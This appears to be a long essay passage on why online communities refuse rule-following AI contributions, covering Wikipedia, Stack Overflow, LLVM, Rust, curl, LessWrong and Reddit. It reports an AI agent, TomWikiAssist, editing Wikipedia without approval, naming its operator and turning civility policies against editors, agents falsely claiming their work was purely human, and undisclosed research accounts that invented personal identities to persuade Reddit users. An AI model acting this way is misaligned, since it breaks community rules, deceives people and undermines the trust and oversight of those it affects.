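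Posner and Saran's result favors the models less clearly than it seems to, because they count every departure from the law as an "error" while acknowledging that some departures may be legitimate. Where a law deliberately leaves judges discretion, judges may depart from its most obvious reading without doing anything wrong.

Posner defends the judges by noting that the students were as strict as the models. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in the lecture. Posner and Saran (2025) call the judges' departures from the rules "essential features" of judging rather than flaws in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they lightly edited. If experienced judges do the job better than students, and differ from them mainly by departing from the rules, the departures may be part of what experience teaches.

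The comparison doesn't establish this. Students get marks for applying the law correctly, whereas federal judges hold their posts for life and have little to fear if they don't. Judges may therefore depart from the rules because they have become wiser or because nobody stops them, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations. The experiment was also small, with 31 judges spread over four versions of the case, or about eight per version.

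*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, covering about 50,000 decisions. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on six sets of short cases. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two. These results suggest that "strict about the law" doesn't quite describe the models.

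The models thus took whichever instruction they received too far. They became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir asked them to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do, but they remained much more rigid than people. On a forum, a model told to follow the written rules might likewise apply them without considering their purpose, even if it could have explained that purpose.

Some legal scholars think that better instructions would not solve the problem. Eric Alston and William Lehr, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), argue that judgement can't be reduced to computation when the values behind a rule are contested and keep changing. They list novel situations, imprecise standards and conflicts between values that have no common measure. The dispute over HagermanBot involved all three to some degree. Nobody had planned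 for a bot that signed everything, the guideline was vague about how much it required, and there was no obvious way to weigh tidy discussions against an editor's wish to be left alone. Contested values made it hard for the editors to decide on a rule, but they settled the dispute with a list that a simple program could easily follow.

People arguing over errors also mix up two kinds of leniency. The workers in Balagopalan and colleagues' study seem to have given the benefit of the doubt fairly generally, to dogs and school lunches as well as to comments. A community could defend that as a policy and write it down. The judges in the war crimes case were more lenient to a defendant who seemed sympathetic, although this had no bearing on the legal question. The equivalent on a forum would be a moderator who overlooks an insult because the poster is popular, and members might reasonably prefer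 a strict machine to that. The experiments on leniency therefore give a community a reason to apply its rules generously, but no reason to let moderators play favorites.

### Rules of tone as weapons

*Rules-lawyering* means winning a dispute by using the wording of a community's rules in a way that defeats their purpose. A rules-lawyer often uses the rules against other people, unlike someone who uses a loophole to get out of a duty.

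Wikipedia's editors have long complained about what they call "civil POV-pushing", where POV stands for "point of view". Suppose an editor wants the article on a herbal remedy to be more favorable. He never insults anyone and thanks people for their patience, but he proposes one small change after another, cites weak studies and reopens each question a month after everyone thought it was settled. Eventually an exhausted expert calls him a crank, and an administrator warns the expert for incivility.

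An administrator can see an insult in a single comment, but would have to read months of edits to see a slant. A civility rule therefore helps the more patient side, regardless of who is right. Wikipedia's editors have responded with a guideline against "gaming the system", which makes it misconduct to use the letter of a policy to frustrate its aims. Another policy prohibits undoing other people's changes to an article more than three times in 24 hours, but editors are not entitled to three, and one who undoes exactly three changes every day can still be penalized.

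In March 2026, an AI agent tried citing the civility policy against editors. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that an account of that name began editing articles about AI safety and forecasting in the first week of the month and created several new ones. Volunteers who check new articles flagged one as machine-written on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built with Claude and running on OpenClaw, the same software the matplotlib agent used, and added a notice to its user page taking responsibility for the accuracy of its work.

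One editor posted a string of characters designed to make Claude models stop responding, and the agent fell silent. Another editor blocked the account and, several days later, asked on its talk page what the agent was for. Blocked users can normally still edit their own talk pages, and the agent answered at length, naming its supposed operator. An editor posted the string again, but this time it didn't work. The agent's published code contained evidence that the operator had changed it in the meantime.

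The agent then wrote a complaint under the heading "Conduct concerns". It cited three Wikipedia policies:

- civility, because an editor had called it a "clanker", a derogatory word for a robot
- harassment, because the string of characters had interfered with its ability to take part in a discussion
- personal attacks, because editors had asked who its operator was

The block prevented it from filing the complaint on the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file it there. Editors instead took away its access to the talk page too.

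By then the agent had broken at least two rules itself. It had written whole articles, which Wikipedia's guideline on language models already prohibited. Editors later replaced that guideline with a broader one, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The agent had also run without permission from the Bot Approval Group. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that it admitted it hadn't applied. It may have broken a third rule by naming its operator, since Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity. Naming the operator was also inconsistent with its complaint that asking for the name was an attack on a private individual.

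TomWikiAssist is another poor example of a machine that kept the written rules, because its presence on the site was a violation from the start. Its tone was courteous, though, and its article on Long Bets, a site for wagers about the future, was competent enough to pass a quick look.

The complaint was not entirely absurd. The civility policy still protects a human editor who breaks a rule, and the agent accepted the block, calling it "fair" on its blog. It objected to being "interrogated about whether I was real enough" afterwards, a line from the blog that 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes. Whether calling it a clanker was uncivil depends on whether an agent counts as an editor, much as the radio forum's ban on insulting members would depend on whether an agent is a member. In 2006, the operator of a Wikipedia bot called AntiVandalBot entered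 it in an election as a joke and had it protest, "Bots are editors too!" The policies still did not settle the question twenty years later.

The charges about the operator are weaker. People who disliked HagermanBot knew where to find Hagerman, and he answered them, often within minutes. Wikipedia's approval process for bots depends on having such an operator, so editors who asked who was behind TomWikiAssist wanted information that is already available for every approved bot. The agent justified not answering by citing a policy meant to protect volunteers from abuse. Experienced editors would have called this rules-lawyering if a person had done it.

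It is less clear that the agent meant to misuse the policies. The operator could have prompted the complaint, and some editors suspected the account was run by a person pretending to be a bot. A model trained on many online disputes might also cite policies just because blocked editors often do.

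## Rules that stood in for human effort

TomWikiAssist's article on Long Bets could pass a quick look. For most of Wikipedia's history, a quick look was a sensible check because anyone who wrote a well-organized article with properly formatted references had usually spent hours on the subject. Many rules about form and tone depend on this link between presentation and effort. A forum that asks for a descriptive title and a full account of the problem gets tidier posts, and it also deters people who don't care enough to make the effort. A language model can write the title and the account in seconds, so the rule no longer deters those people.

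On this explanation, members refuse machine contributions because good writing used to tell them that somebody had done the work, and now it doesn't.

### Why a signal has to cost something

A *proxy* is an observable feature that a community uses as a sign of something it cares about but can't see directly. Members of the radio forum can't see whether a stranger has ever opened up a radio, so they look at whether the post names the model, describes the hum and lists what the writer has already tried.

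The economist Michael Spence worked out in 1973 when people can rely on a sign like this. It has to cost less for those who have the hidden quality than for those who lack it. Let *B* be what a contributor gains from being taken seriously, *w* the cost of a convincing post to someone who has done the work, and *u* the cost to someone who hasn't. Convincing posts come only from people who have done the work if

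*w* < *B* < *u*

Suppose a contributor will spend up to an hour to be taken seriously. Someone who has just repaired a radio can describe the repair convincingly in ten minutes. Someone who hasn't would need three hours of reading to sound as convincing, so they don't post. If a language model lets each of them write a convincing post in a minute, both will post, and even if neither lies, readers can't tell from how convincing a post sounds which of them did the repair.

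Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the related observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. With language models, much of the aiming happens in training, when developers reward answers that people judge to be good. This improves the answers but also teaches the model whatever makes an answer look good. The person who posts the answer may never have thought about how to impress the forum.

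### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

The best measurements of this effect come from Freelancer.com, where employers advertise small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs advertised between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. They had a language model score proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the job details and avoided boilerplate. They also measured how long workers took to apply after opening an advertisement.

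Before ChatGPT, employers valued tailored proposals. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Tailoring was useful to employers because it predicted effort, which in turn predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models became common, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those with higher scores tended to have taken less time.

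The old signal took little effort. Workers had spent an average of about a minute and a half on each application, which was apparently enough to separate those who had read the advertisement from those who were applying for everything.

Other things changed over the same period, so language models may not be responsible for the whole decline. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and the share from workers who had never been hired on the site rose from 13 to 21 percent. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

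Those two figures come from the simulation. On the actual site, employers filled jobs at 97 percent of the earlier rate, and workers completed them at 99 percent of it. Even in the simulation, employers came out slightly ahead because they paid lower wages. Able workers bore most of the loss, since their proposals no longer stood out. If forums work in the same way, careful newcomers have the most to lose, because without a reputation they had only their writing to recommend them. Forums are also worse placed than employers, who can choose the cheapest bid when they can't judge quality.

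### Bad posts and too many posts

Losing the signal can cause two problems, which an invented example helps to separate. Suppose volunteers on a question-and-answer site spend 15 minutes checking each post. People send 60 well-formed posts a day, of which 48 are sound, meaning correct and useful. Machines then add 190 well-formed posts a day, of which 57 are sound. Later, better machines replace them and also send 190 a day, of which 171 are sound.

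| | People only | With the first machines | With the better machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts a day | 60 | 250 | 250 |
| Sound posts | 48 (80%) | 105 (42%) | 219 (87.6%) |
| Hours of checking | 15 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Checking time per sound post | 19 minutes | 36 minutes | 17 minutes |

When the first machines arrive, members can raise the *quality objection*, which is that most posts are now bad. Better machines remove this objection completely, because the average post is then sounder than when only people wrote. They do not remove the *workload objection*, which is that nobody has 62.5 hours a day to do the work.

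How serious the workload is depends on whether the volunteers have to read every post. Suppose they have 20 hours a day, enough to check 80 posts picked at random. They find about 34 sound posts with the first machines and about 70 with the better ones, compared with 48 before any machines arrived. The better machines therefore leave them better off, provided they can accept 170 unchecked posts.

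### Stack Overflow's ban

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, made both objections within days of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, when its moderators temporarily banned answers written with it. They said that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low", according to Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. They also said that people had posted thousands of these answers, and that often only a detailed reading by someone who knew the subject could show that one was bad. The workload had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who looked after quality, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*.

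The moderators would penalize someone for posting a ChatGPT answer even if the answer would normally have been acceptable. They knowingly excluded some acceptable answers because finding them took too much effort.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues later checked the claim about quality. They gave 517 of the site's questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and found incorrect information in 52 percent of its answers. They also had 12 programmers compare ChatGPT's answers with human-written answers that the askers had accepted.

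The programmers preferred the human answer 65 percent of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77 percent were wrong. They failed to recognize wrong answers 39 percent of the time, and seven attributed this to explanations that seemed logical and insightful and to thorough, easy-to-read solutions. Four said they liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language. One said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

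The programmers could tell which answer came from the machine 81 percent of the time, so the style mostly didn't mislead them about the author, but it still seems to have reassured them about the content. That would make sense if people had learned over many years that patient, orderly explanations come from someone who understands the subject, and couldn't easily stop trusting them. However, the group had only twelve people, and the 77 percent depends partly on how many wrong answers they saw. On average they still rated the human answers as more correct, so good style only weakened their judgement.

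GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the 52 percent figure is weak evidence about current models. Stack Overflow's ban outlasted GPT-3.5, but it was contested. In 2023, moderators went on strike over a policy from the company that runs the site. According to their statement, *Moderation Strike*, the policy made AI-generated content "de facto allowed". *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (2026), a study of how contributors reacted to the company's AI projects, also mentions people vandalizing content. The company later tried out AI answers on some of its other sites while the ban remained in place, according to DevClass's *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. Those answers stayed hidden until members had checked and edited them, which protects readers from bad answers but gives the volunteers more to check.

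*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that new questions on Stack Overflow fell from 109,120 in November 2022 to 969 in September 2026. The monthly number of questions had already fallen by nearly half between its peak in March 2014 and ChatGPT's release, so AI can't be the only cause. A senior manager at the company replied that the site's knowledge has not disappeared and that people have changed how they get at it, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026).

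The people best able to check answers may be leaving too. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). None of this shows that the ban was a mistake, because programmers could ask a chatbot directly whether or not Stack Overflow accepted its answers.

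### How software projects now state the norm

LLVM is a collection of tools for building compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a computer can run. Its developers had always received some useless contributions, but an unwritten norm against them was enough until language models made it easy to break. The developers wrote a formal rule after the number of useless contributions made with language models rose during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*.

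Under LLVM's policy, contributors may use any tool, but a person must read and review the output before asking anyone else to. The developers also adopted a "golden rule", under which the project should gain more from a contribution than its reviewers spend on it. They call a contribution that fails this test an *extractive contribution*, a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. Matplotlib's Tim Hoffmann made much the same point when he said that agents change the balance between generating and reviewing code.

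Under the golden rule, a patch's value can depend on who sends it as well as on the code. LLVM's developers explain that maintainers used to review almost anything, because sending a change suggested that the sender might become a long-term contributor. Suppose a beginner's patch takes two hours to review and saves the project one hour of work. Judged by itself, the patch is extractive. But if one beginner in twenty stays and contributes another 100 hours of work, the patch brings in an average of five more hours, and reviewing it is worthwhile. The same patch from an agent that will never return takes two hours to review and saves only one. Maintainers can therefore accept the beginner's patch and refuse the agent's while applying the same standard to both.

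This reasoning doesn't justify refusing a machine whose work is plainly worth the trouble, and the developers have made an exception for a bot that uses language models to maintain some of the project's build files. They also give the example of a contribution that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler change preserves the meaning of programs. They call the proof "a strong signal of value and correctness". It doesn't matter how little effort the proof took, because a reviewer can rely on it without trusting whoever sent it.

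For other contributions, the golden rule is hard to apply. The developers admit that nobody can weigh the factors objectively, and they leave the decision to the maintainers. A contributor who reads the policy carefully still can't be sure they have complied.

The developers of the programming language Rust adopted a stricter LLM policy for their main code repository in August 2026. In *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, Jynn Nelson (2026), the policy's original author, gives three reasons for it. One is that a polished, well-tested pull request no longer means that someone put in time and understood the change. Because it used to, reviewers were reluctant to close pull requests and treated them as a sign that the sender wanted to join and be mentored. Now the sender may not understand the code, may not intend to stay, or may not be a person.

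Another reason is reviewers' workload. The repository had 1,281 open pull requests when Nelson wrote, but Rust had long had more people willing to write code than to review it. Nelson argues that most of a reviewer's effort goes into deciding whether a change is a good idea, and that the code is in some ways the least important part. That would help explain why maintainers told METR they would reject about half of the AI code that passed its tests.

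Rust's policy allows code created by a language model only if the author has arranged the change beforehand, discloses the model's role and meets a higher standard than for code written by hand. For example, such code must always come with tests and must not touch critical parts of the system. Nobody has to review it unless they have volunteered. Reviewers may not accuse people of using a model because of how their writing sounds, since "style is not evidence". In effect, the project no longer judges effort by how polished a pull request is and instead asks contributors to declare how they made it.

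That declaration takes no effort to fake, and the agents falsely claimed their work was purely human. Nelson concedes that parts of the policy are unenforceable but wants a clear rule anyway, so that moderators can judge what people did without guessing at their intentions. Previously, the rules were unpublished and amounted in practice to "anything goes, as long as it's not obviously horrible", so newcomers could have their work closed for reasons they had no way of knowing.

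Some supporters may have had reasons other than the ones Nelson gives. Some Rust developers think AI does so much damage to society and the climate that no use of it is acceptable, while others find it valuable. The policy is a compromise between these two groups. Effort and reviewing time may have been the concerns they could agree on.

### From worthless bug reports to too many good ones

Testing whether better models make the objection go away requires a community that received bad machine contributions and then good ones, and curl's comes close. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Its developers invite anyone to report security flaws, and in 2019 they began paying for reports of real ones. By the time they ended the payments, they had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities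 and paid more than $100,000.

In earlier years, more than 15 percent of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 fewer than 5 percent did, largely because people were sending in plausible reports of flaws that a language model had made up. According to Stenberg, three or four members of the security team each spent half an hour to three hours on every report, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. If one report in twenty is real, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for every vulnerability it finds. The developers stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

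By April the bad reports had almost vanished. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that nearly every report now involved AI, but that most were very good and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16 percent. Asked what the project had changed, he answered under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That isn't quite right, because the developers had just stopped paying for reports, which must have discouraged some people from sending bad ones. But etn.se's *New problem* reports that maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js backed up his account of the change. Better tools probably explain most of the improvement.

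Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, so the team had more false alarms than in 2025 even though a larger share of reports were real. For every 100 reports in 2025, fewer than 5 described real vulnerabilities and about 95 did not. The team now received 200 in the same time, of which about 30 described real vulnerabilities and 170 did not, although more of those 170 described ordinary bugs.

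Reports of real flaws also take longer to deal with. The team can dismiss an invented flaw once somebody recognizes it as false, but for a real one they have to write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish a detailed warning. The hypothetical example ignores this difference because it assumes 15 minutes for every post. If better machines send the same number of reports but more of them are real, the team may have to work more hours.

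By late May, Stenberg was spending almost all his time on security reports, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. From 26 October, the developers required people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, hoping that outsiders would share the work. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts before it, Stenberg describes this as a survival strategy for maintainers close to their limit.

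### Whether better models or automated review would help

The prediction that better models would remove the objection was therefore right about the quality of reports at curl, which improved surprisingly quickly, but wrong about the workload, which grew. curl is an unusually hard case because its developers have to read every report in case it describes a flaw that puts users at risk, whereas a forum can leave posts unchecked. They also can't dismiss minor vulnerabilities, since someone else can appeal and have the flaw officially listed.

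A model with better judgement could still reduce the load by sending fewer reports. Stenberg complains that many reports describe real flaws that involve bizarre combinations of options and would almost never cause trouble in practice. Better models might recognize this and say so, but the people running them might still report the flaws, because finding vulnerabilities earns public credit.

Automated review helps most when many contributions are bad. In the invented example, suppose a program picked out every unsound post without error and the volunteers checked only the rest. This would cut their work from 62.5 hours to about 26 with the first machines, but only to about 55 with the better ones, because nearly all the better machines' posts are sound and somebody still has to read them. To save more time, the program would have to accept posts without anyone reading them.

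Current practice at curl falls between these arrangements. Stenberg, curl's founder, reports in *ignore the slop* and neighboring posts that AI reviewers often find a problem or two in a change after people can't find any more, but aren't good enough to replace human reviewers. In May 2026, a scan of curl with Mythos, a model that Anthropic had so far given only to selected organizations, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team was left with one. Models have improved since then, so this kind of error may already be rarer.

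Even a perfect automatic reviewer would not give people the understanding of the code that they gain partly by reviewing it themselves. Stenberg wants to know how curl works because it helps him make decisions and fix faults, and Nelson wants Rust's developers to keep a mental model of their code. A project could decide that it no longer needs anyone to understand its code, and some probably will, but that would change what its members want from the project rather than give them an easier way to get it.

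Communities could also charge a fee to replace the deterrent that effort once provided. People have often suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. In Spence's terms, a fee would put off those who expect their reports to fail while costing serious researchers little. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would also stop some people who had found real flaws.

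Dislike of machines is a poor explanation of what happened at curl. In January 2026, its developers were still promising to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who sent in AI slop. When the reports became accurate, opponents of AI told Stenberg to ignore them, but he refused because that would leave users exposed to real flaws. He still asks reporters to write the first paragraph themselves, arguing that anyone who can't explain a flaw in a few sentences doesn't understand it well enough to report it. A model could easily write that paragraph too, but he also considers it rude to drop a long machine-written text into a conversation between people.

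## Norms about who is speaking

Stenberg may ask people to write the first paragraph of a bug report themselves because he wants to hear from the person who sent it. This suggests a second reason why members refuse contributions that follow the written rules. Some norms concern who is speaking and the speaker's relationship to everyone else, so nobody can satisfy them by improving the text.

The two explanations predict different behavior. If good writing matters only as a sign of effort, we would expect members to accept a machine's contribution once they have a better way to check it, as LLVM's developers did when a contribution came with a proof. If members care about who is speaking, we would expect them to sometimes object to a contribution they know is good, and to change their minds about a text when they learn who wrote it.

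### Four things members may expect of a speaker

Suppose a post on the radio forum reads, "Replace the capacitor next to the rectifier. I did that on the same model last year and the hum stopped." Members may expect several things of whoever posted it:

- *Testimony*: the speaker believes what the post says and vouches for it, so others can rely on it without checking everything themselves.
- *Lived experience*: the speaker has had such a radio on the bench and repaired it.
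- *Accountability*: if the advice ruins a radio, members can ask the speaker what went wrong, blame them, and expect them to learn from it.
- *Membership*: answering builds a tie between the speaker and the person who asked, who may help someone else next year.

These norms don't all exclude machines. A machine could disclose what it is, or a person could check a machine's text and post it under their own name:

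| Norm | Could a disclosed machine meet it? | Could a person who checks the text meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Disputed, though readers could learn how reliable it is | Yes, if they believe every claim and can defend it |
| Lived experience | Only for things it has done itself, such as running tests | Only for experiences they have had |
| Accountability | Partly, if an operator answers for it or it can learn from correction | Yes |
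| Membership | Only if members want ties with a machine | Yes, if they stay and take part |

Checking can't make an invented experience true. Someone posting a machine-written answer about a repair can look up where the capacitor is, but they have to delete a claim that they did the repair last year unless they actually did it. HagermanBot, on the other hand, did fairly well on accountability because people could take their complaints to its operator, Hagerman.

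Members who meet such norms for long enough usually acquire *standing*, meaning they are entitled to take part, testify or complain in the community. Many of the Wikipedia editors who dismissed TomWikiAssist's complaint about incivility presumably thought it had no standing to make one.

### What Reddit's moderators object to

In the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed fifteen people who together moderated more than 100 subreddits (*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, 2025). The moderators' reasons for restricting AI fell into three overlapping groups.

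Nine moderators complained about poor content, such as invented citations or answers that hedged too much. Eight had seen malicious uses and worried about the work of running the community. One described accounts that used automated comments to build up a reputation and then tried to sway discussion of the news.

Ten moderators gave reasons about social dynamics. They thought their communities existed for people to share what people had made, so even a good machine contribution wouldn't serve that purpose. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where people explain difficult subjects simply, said that even if an AI's answer was accurate, the site was "for people to write in their own words". A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, where people write stories from a suggested idea, said the subreddit gave writers a chance to practise, and that nobody practises by feeding the idea to ChatGPT. Matplotlib's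 maintainers kept easy issues for beginners for a similar reason.

Some of the moderators would accept a machine's help if the contribution was still the person's own. One from r/AskHistorians thought it would be fine for an expert on German history to write an answer in German and have ChatGPT translate it, although every English word would come from the model. That answer would satisfy a norm of testimony but break a ban on generated text.

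The interviews can't show how common these views are, because Lloyd and colleagues chose communities that already restricted AI. When they collected subreddits' rules that summer, only about 4 percent of subreddits had a rule about AI, compared with 20 percent of the largest 1 percent. The moderators may also have given respectable reasons for a dislike they already had. Most objected on several grounds, so it is hard to know what they would do if quality improved and nothing else did.

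Lloyd and colleagues expect better models to resolve the complaints about accuracy and prose. They are less sure about objections to how people produce a contribution. Those objections may fade if people come to see AI as another spellchecker, or grow if people look for places to get away from it.

The same researchers had found earlier that subreddits for social support were less likely than others to have a rule about AI, which is surprising if lived experience matters most there. Lloyd and colleagues warn against reading this as a lack of concern, and the expectation that support comes from a person may have been a passive norm that nobody had yet broken. But members may also mind less than the researchers suppose, and a count of rules can't show which explanation is right.

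### LessWrong's attempt to protect testimony

LessWrong, a forum for long essays about reasoning and AI, has tried to turn a norm about speakers into a written rule. Its 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from using any AI text. Established users could have a model's help if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result, spent at least a minute on every 50 words and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. An AI agent could post only with a human collaborator who vouched for the result, unless it had little-known information that it believed would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

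The moderators later admitted that the rule about style had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. They replaced it in 2026, in the post *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Text that a model has written or substantially edited must now go into a marked block that names the model. Writers don't have to label light editing, or facts and arguments that they found with a model's help and put into their own words.

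The moderators took much of their reasoning from *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the LessWrong user TsviBT, who argues that readers want to engage with the thinking that produced a text, and that a model's text has no such thinking behind it. The moderators pointed out that their policy doesn't depend on the second claim. If another person or a machine did the thinking, the text still misinforms readers about what the poster believes. For example, a reader may ask why the poster is so confident about a claim, and the poster may reread it and find that they aren't confident at all.

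According to the essay, people stake part of their reputation on what they assert. Readers remember who was right about which subjects, ask follow-up questions, and trace claims back to whoever first made them. Suppose Bob and Carol both warn David about Alice. David has two witnesses if each of them dealt with Alice, but only one if both are repeating what Eve told them. He can find out which by asking them. Text from a model blends what many people have written, and David usually has nobody to ask about it.

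The essay also argues against posting a model's text. If the text makes surprising claims that the poster hasn't investigated, they shouldn't post it. If they have investigated the claims, they can write something better themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is no reason to post it. This argument is weak because it assumes that anyone who understands a subject can write about it well, which isn't true of the German historian or of many native speakers.

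Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, raised a practical version of this objection in the comments. He often dictates a rough draft, has the model Gemini turn it into prose in his own style, and edits the result until he is happy with it. He thought the policy as worded would require him to label several of his most widely read posts as AI output, and that readers would then skip them. He suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves.

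A moderator answered that this was roughly the real standard, but that people were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it, including many with high reputations on the site. Another commenter's experience supports this. He dictated two-thirds of a long series, had Claude clean up the transcripts, and at first saw no difference between the results and his normal writing. He later found the drafts basically useless and rewrote almost every sentence by hand. He mostly blamed his own dictation, which left out steps he knew too well to notice were missing.

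Other commenters thought the policy targeted the wrong thing. One cared much more about whether a model had supplied the facts than about whether it had chosen the words, but the policy doesn't require a label when a person rephrases a model's claims. Another argued that people are terrible at testimony too, and proposed giving models their own accounts, which would gain or lose reputation like anyone else's. Readers could then track a disclosed machine's record, which is one of the kinds of accountability the essay calls for.

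One moderator partly disagreed with the reasoning. He worried less about false statements beginning with "I" than about posters breaking the implied promise that every sentence in a post is worth somebody's attention. A poster can break that promise even after reading a model's text and agreeing with it.

The policy is also hard to enforce. The moderators use an automatic detector and their own sense of what sounds like a model, and they reassured Nanda that his posts had scored zero. But the norm concerns what the author believes, and a detector examines only the wording, so an author who believes every line of a model's draft may fail the test, while one who has disguised a draft they never thought about may pass. The moderators offer to look at borderline cases before publication, which helps honest authors but does little about dishonest ones.

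### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a subreddit with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a *delta*, so the community has its own measure of persuasion. Researchers from the University of Zurich used this measure to test language models on members who didn't know they were taking part.

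The researchers described the design in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). From November 2024 to March 2025, they did the following:

1. They selected new posts that people could answer without knowing about recent events, and assigned each at random to one of three conditions.
2. They had language models write sixteen possible replies to each post. Another model compared the replies in a knock-out tournament and chose a winner.
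3. One of the researchers read the winning reply to make sure it was not harmful. An account that did not disclose the use of AI then posted it, usually after about a quarter of an hour.

| Condition | What the models had to work with | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | The post, plus the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed from earlier posts | 18% | 13–25% |
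| Generic | The post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | The post, and training on comments that had won deltas in the past | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments, for comparison | | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalized comments did better than 98 percent of the forum's most experienced persuaders. The comments from the community-aligned model, which the researchers had trained to match the community's style and "implicit norms", did worst of the three types. They came from a single model, while the other types drew on three, so the comparison doesn't show that following those norms makes a comment less persuasive.

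The success rates are probably somewhat too high. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478. The Decoder reported that over the whole experiment the accounts won 137 deltas with 1,783 comments, or 7.7 percent, still nearly three times the human rate. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the study had no controls for other bots or for trolls. Even so, the accounts clearly did well by the community's own standard. They collected more than 10,000 reputation points, and the researchers reported that no member had ever voiced a suspicion that an AI was writing.

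As part of the method, the accounts lied about who was speaking. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a shelter for victims of domestic violence. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses 1,532 of the comments. The accounts claimed some kind of identity in 43 percent of them and appealed to personal experience in 65 percent. A language model classified the comments, so the exact shares are uncertain. Earlier research found that most human counter-arguments on the forum don't appeal to any authority, including the writer's own experience. Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis does not show whether invented experiences won more deltas than plain arguments.

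The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologized, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify this and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

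Casey Fiesler, who had led the study of 1,000 subreddits' rules, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the community could still serve its purpose if people no longer trusted that they weren't debating bots. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, announced legal demands against the researchers, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported.

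The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It initially told the moderators that the risks had been minimal and that blocking publication would be out of proportion. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* quotes a Reddit spokesperson as saying that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. If so, the company's software detected accounts that the members had missed.

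The second explanation predicts the members' change of mind. The comments were the same before and after 26 April, and members had rewarded many of them. A defect in the text can't explain why they rejected the comments only after that date.

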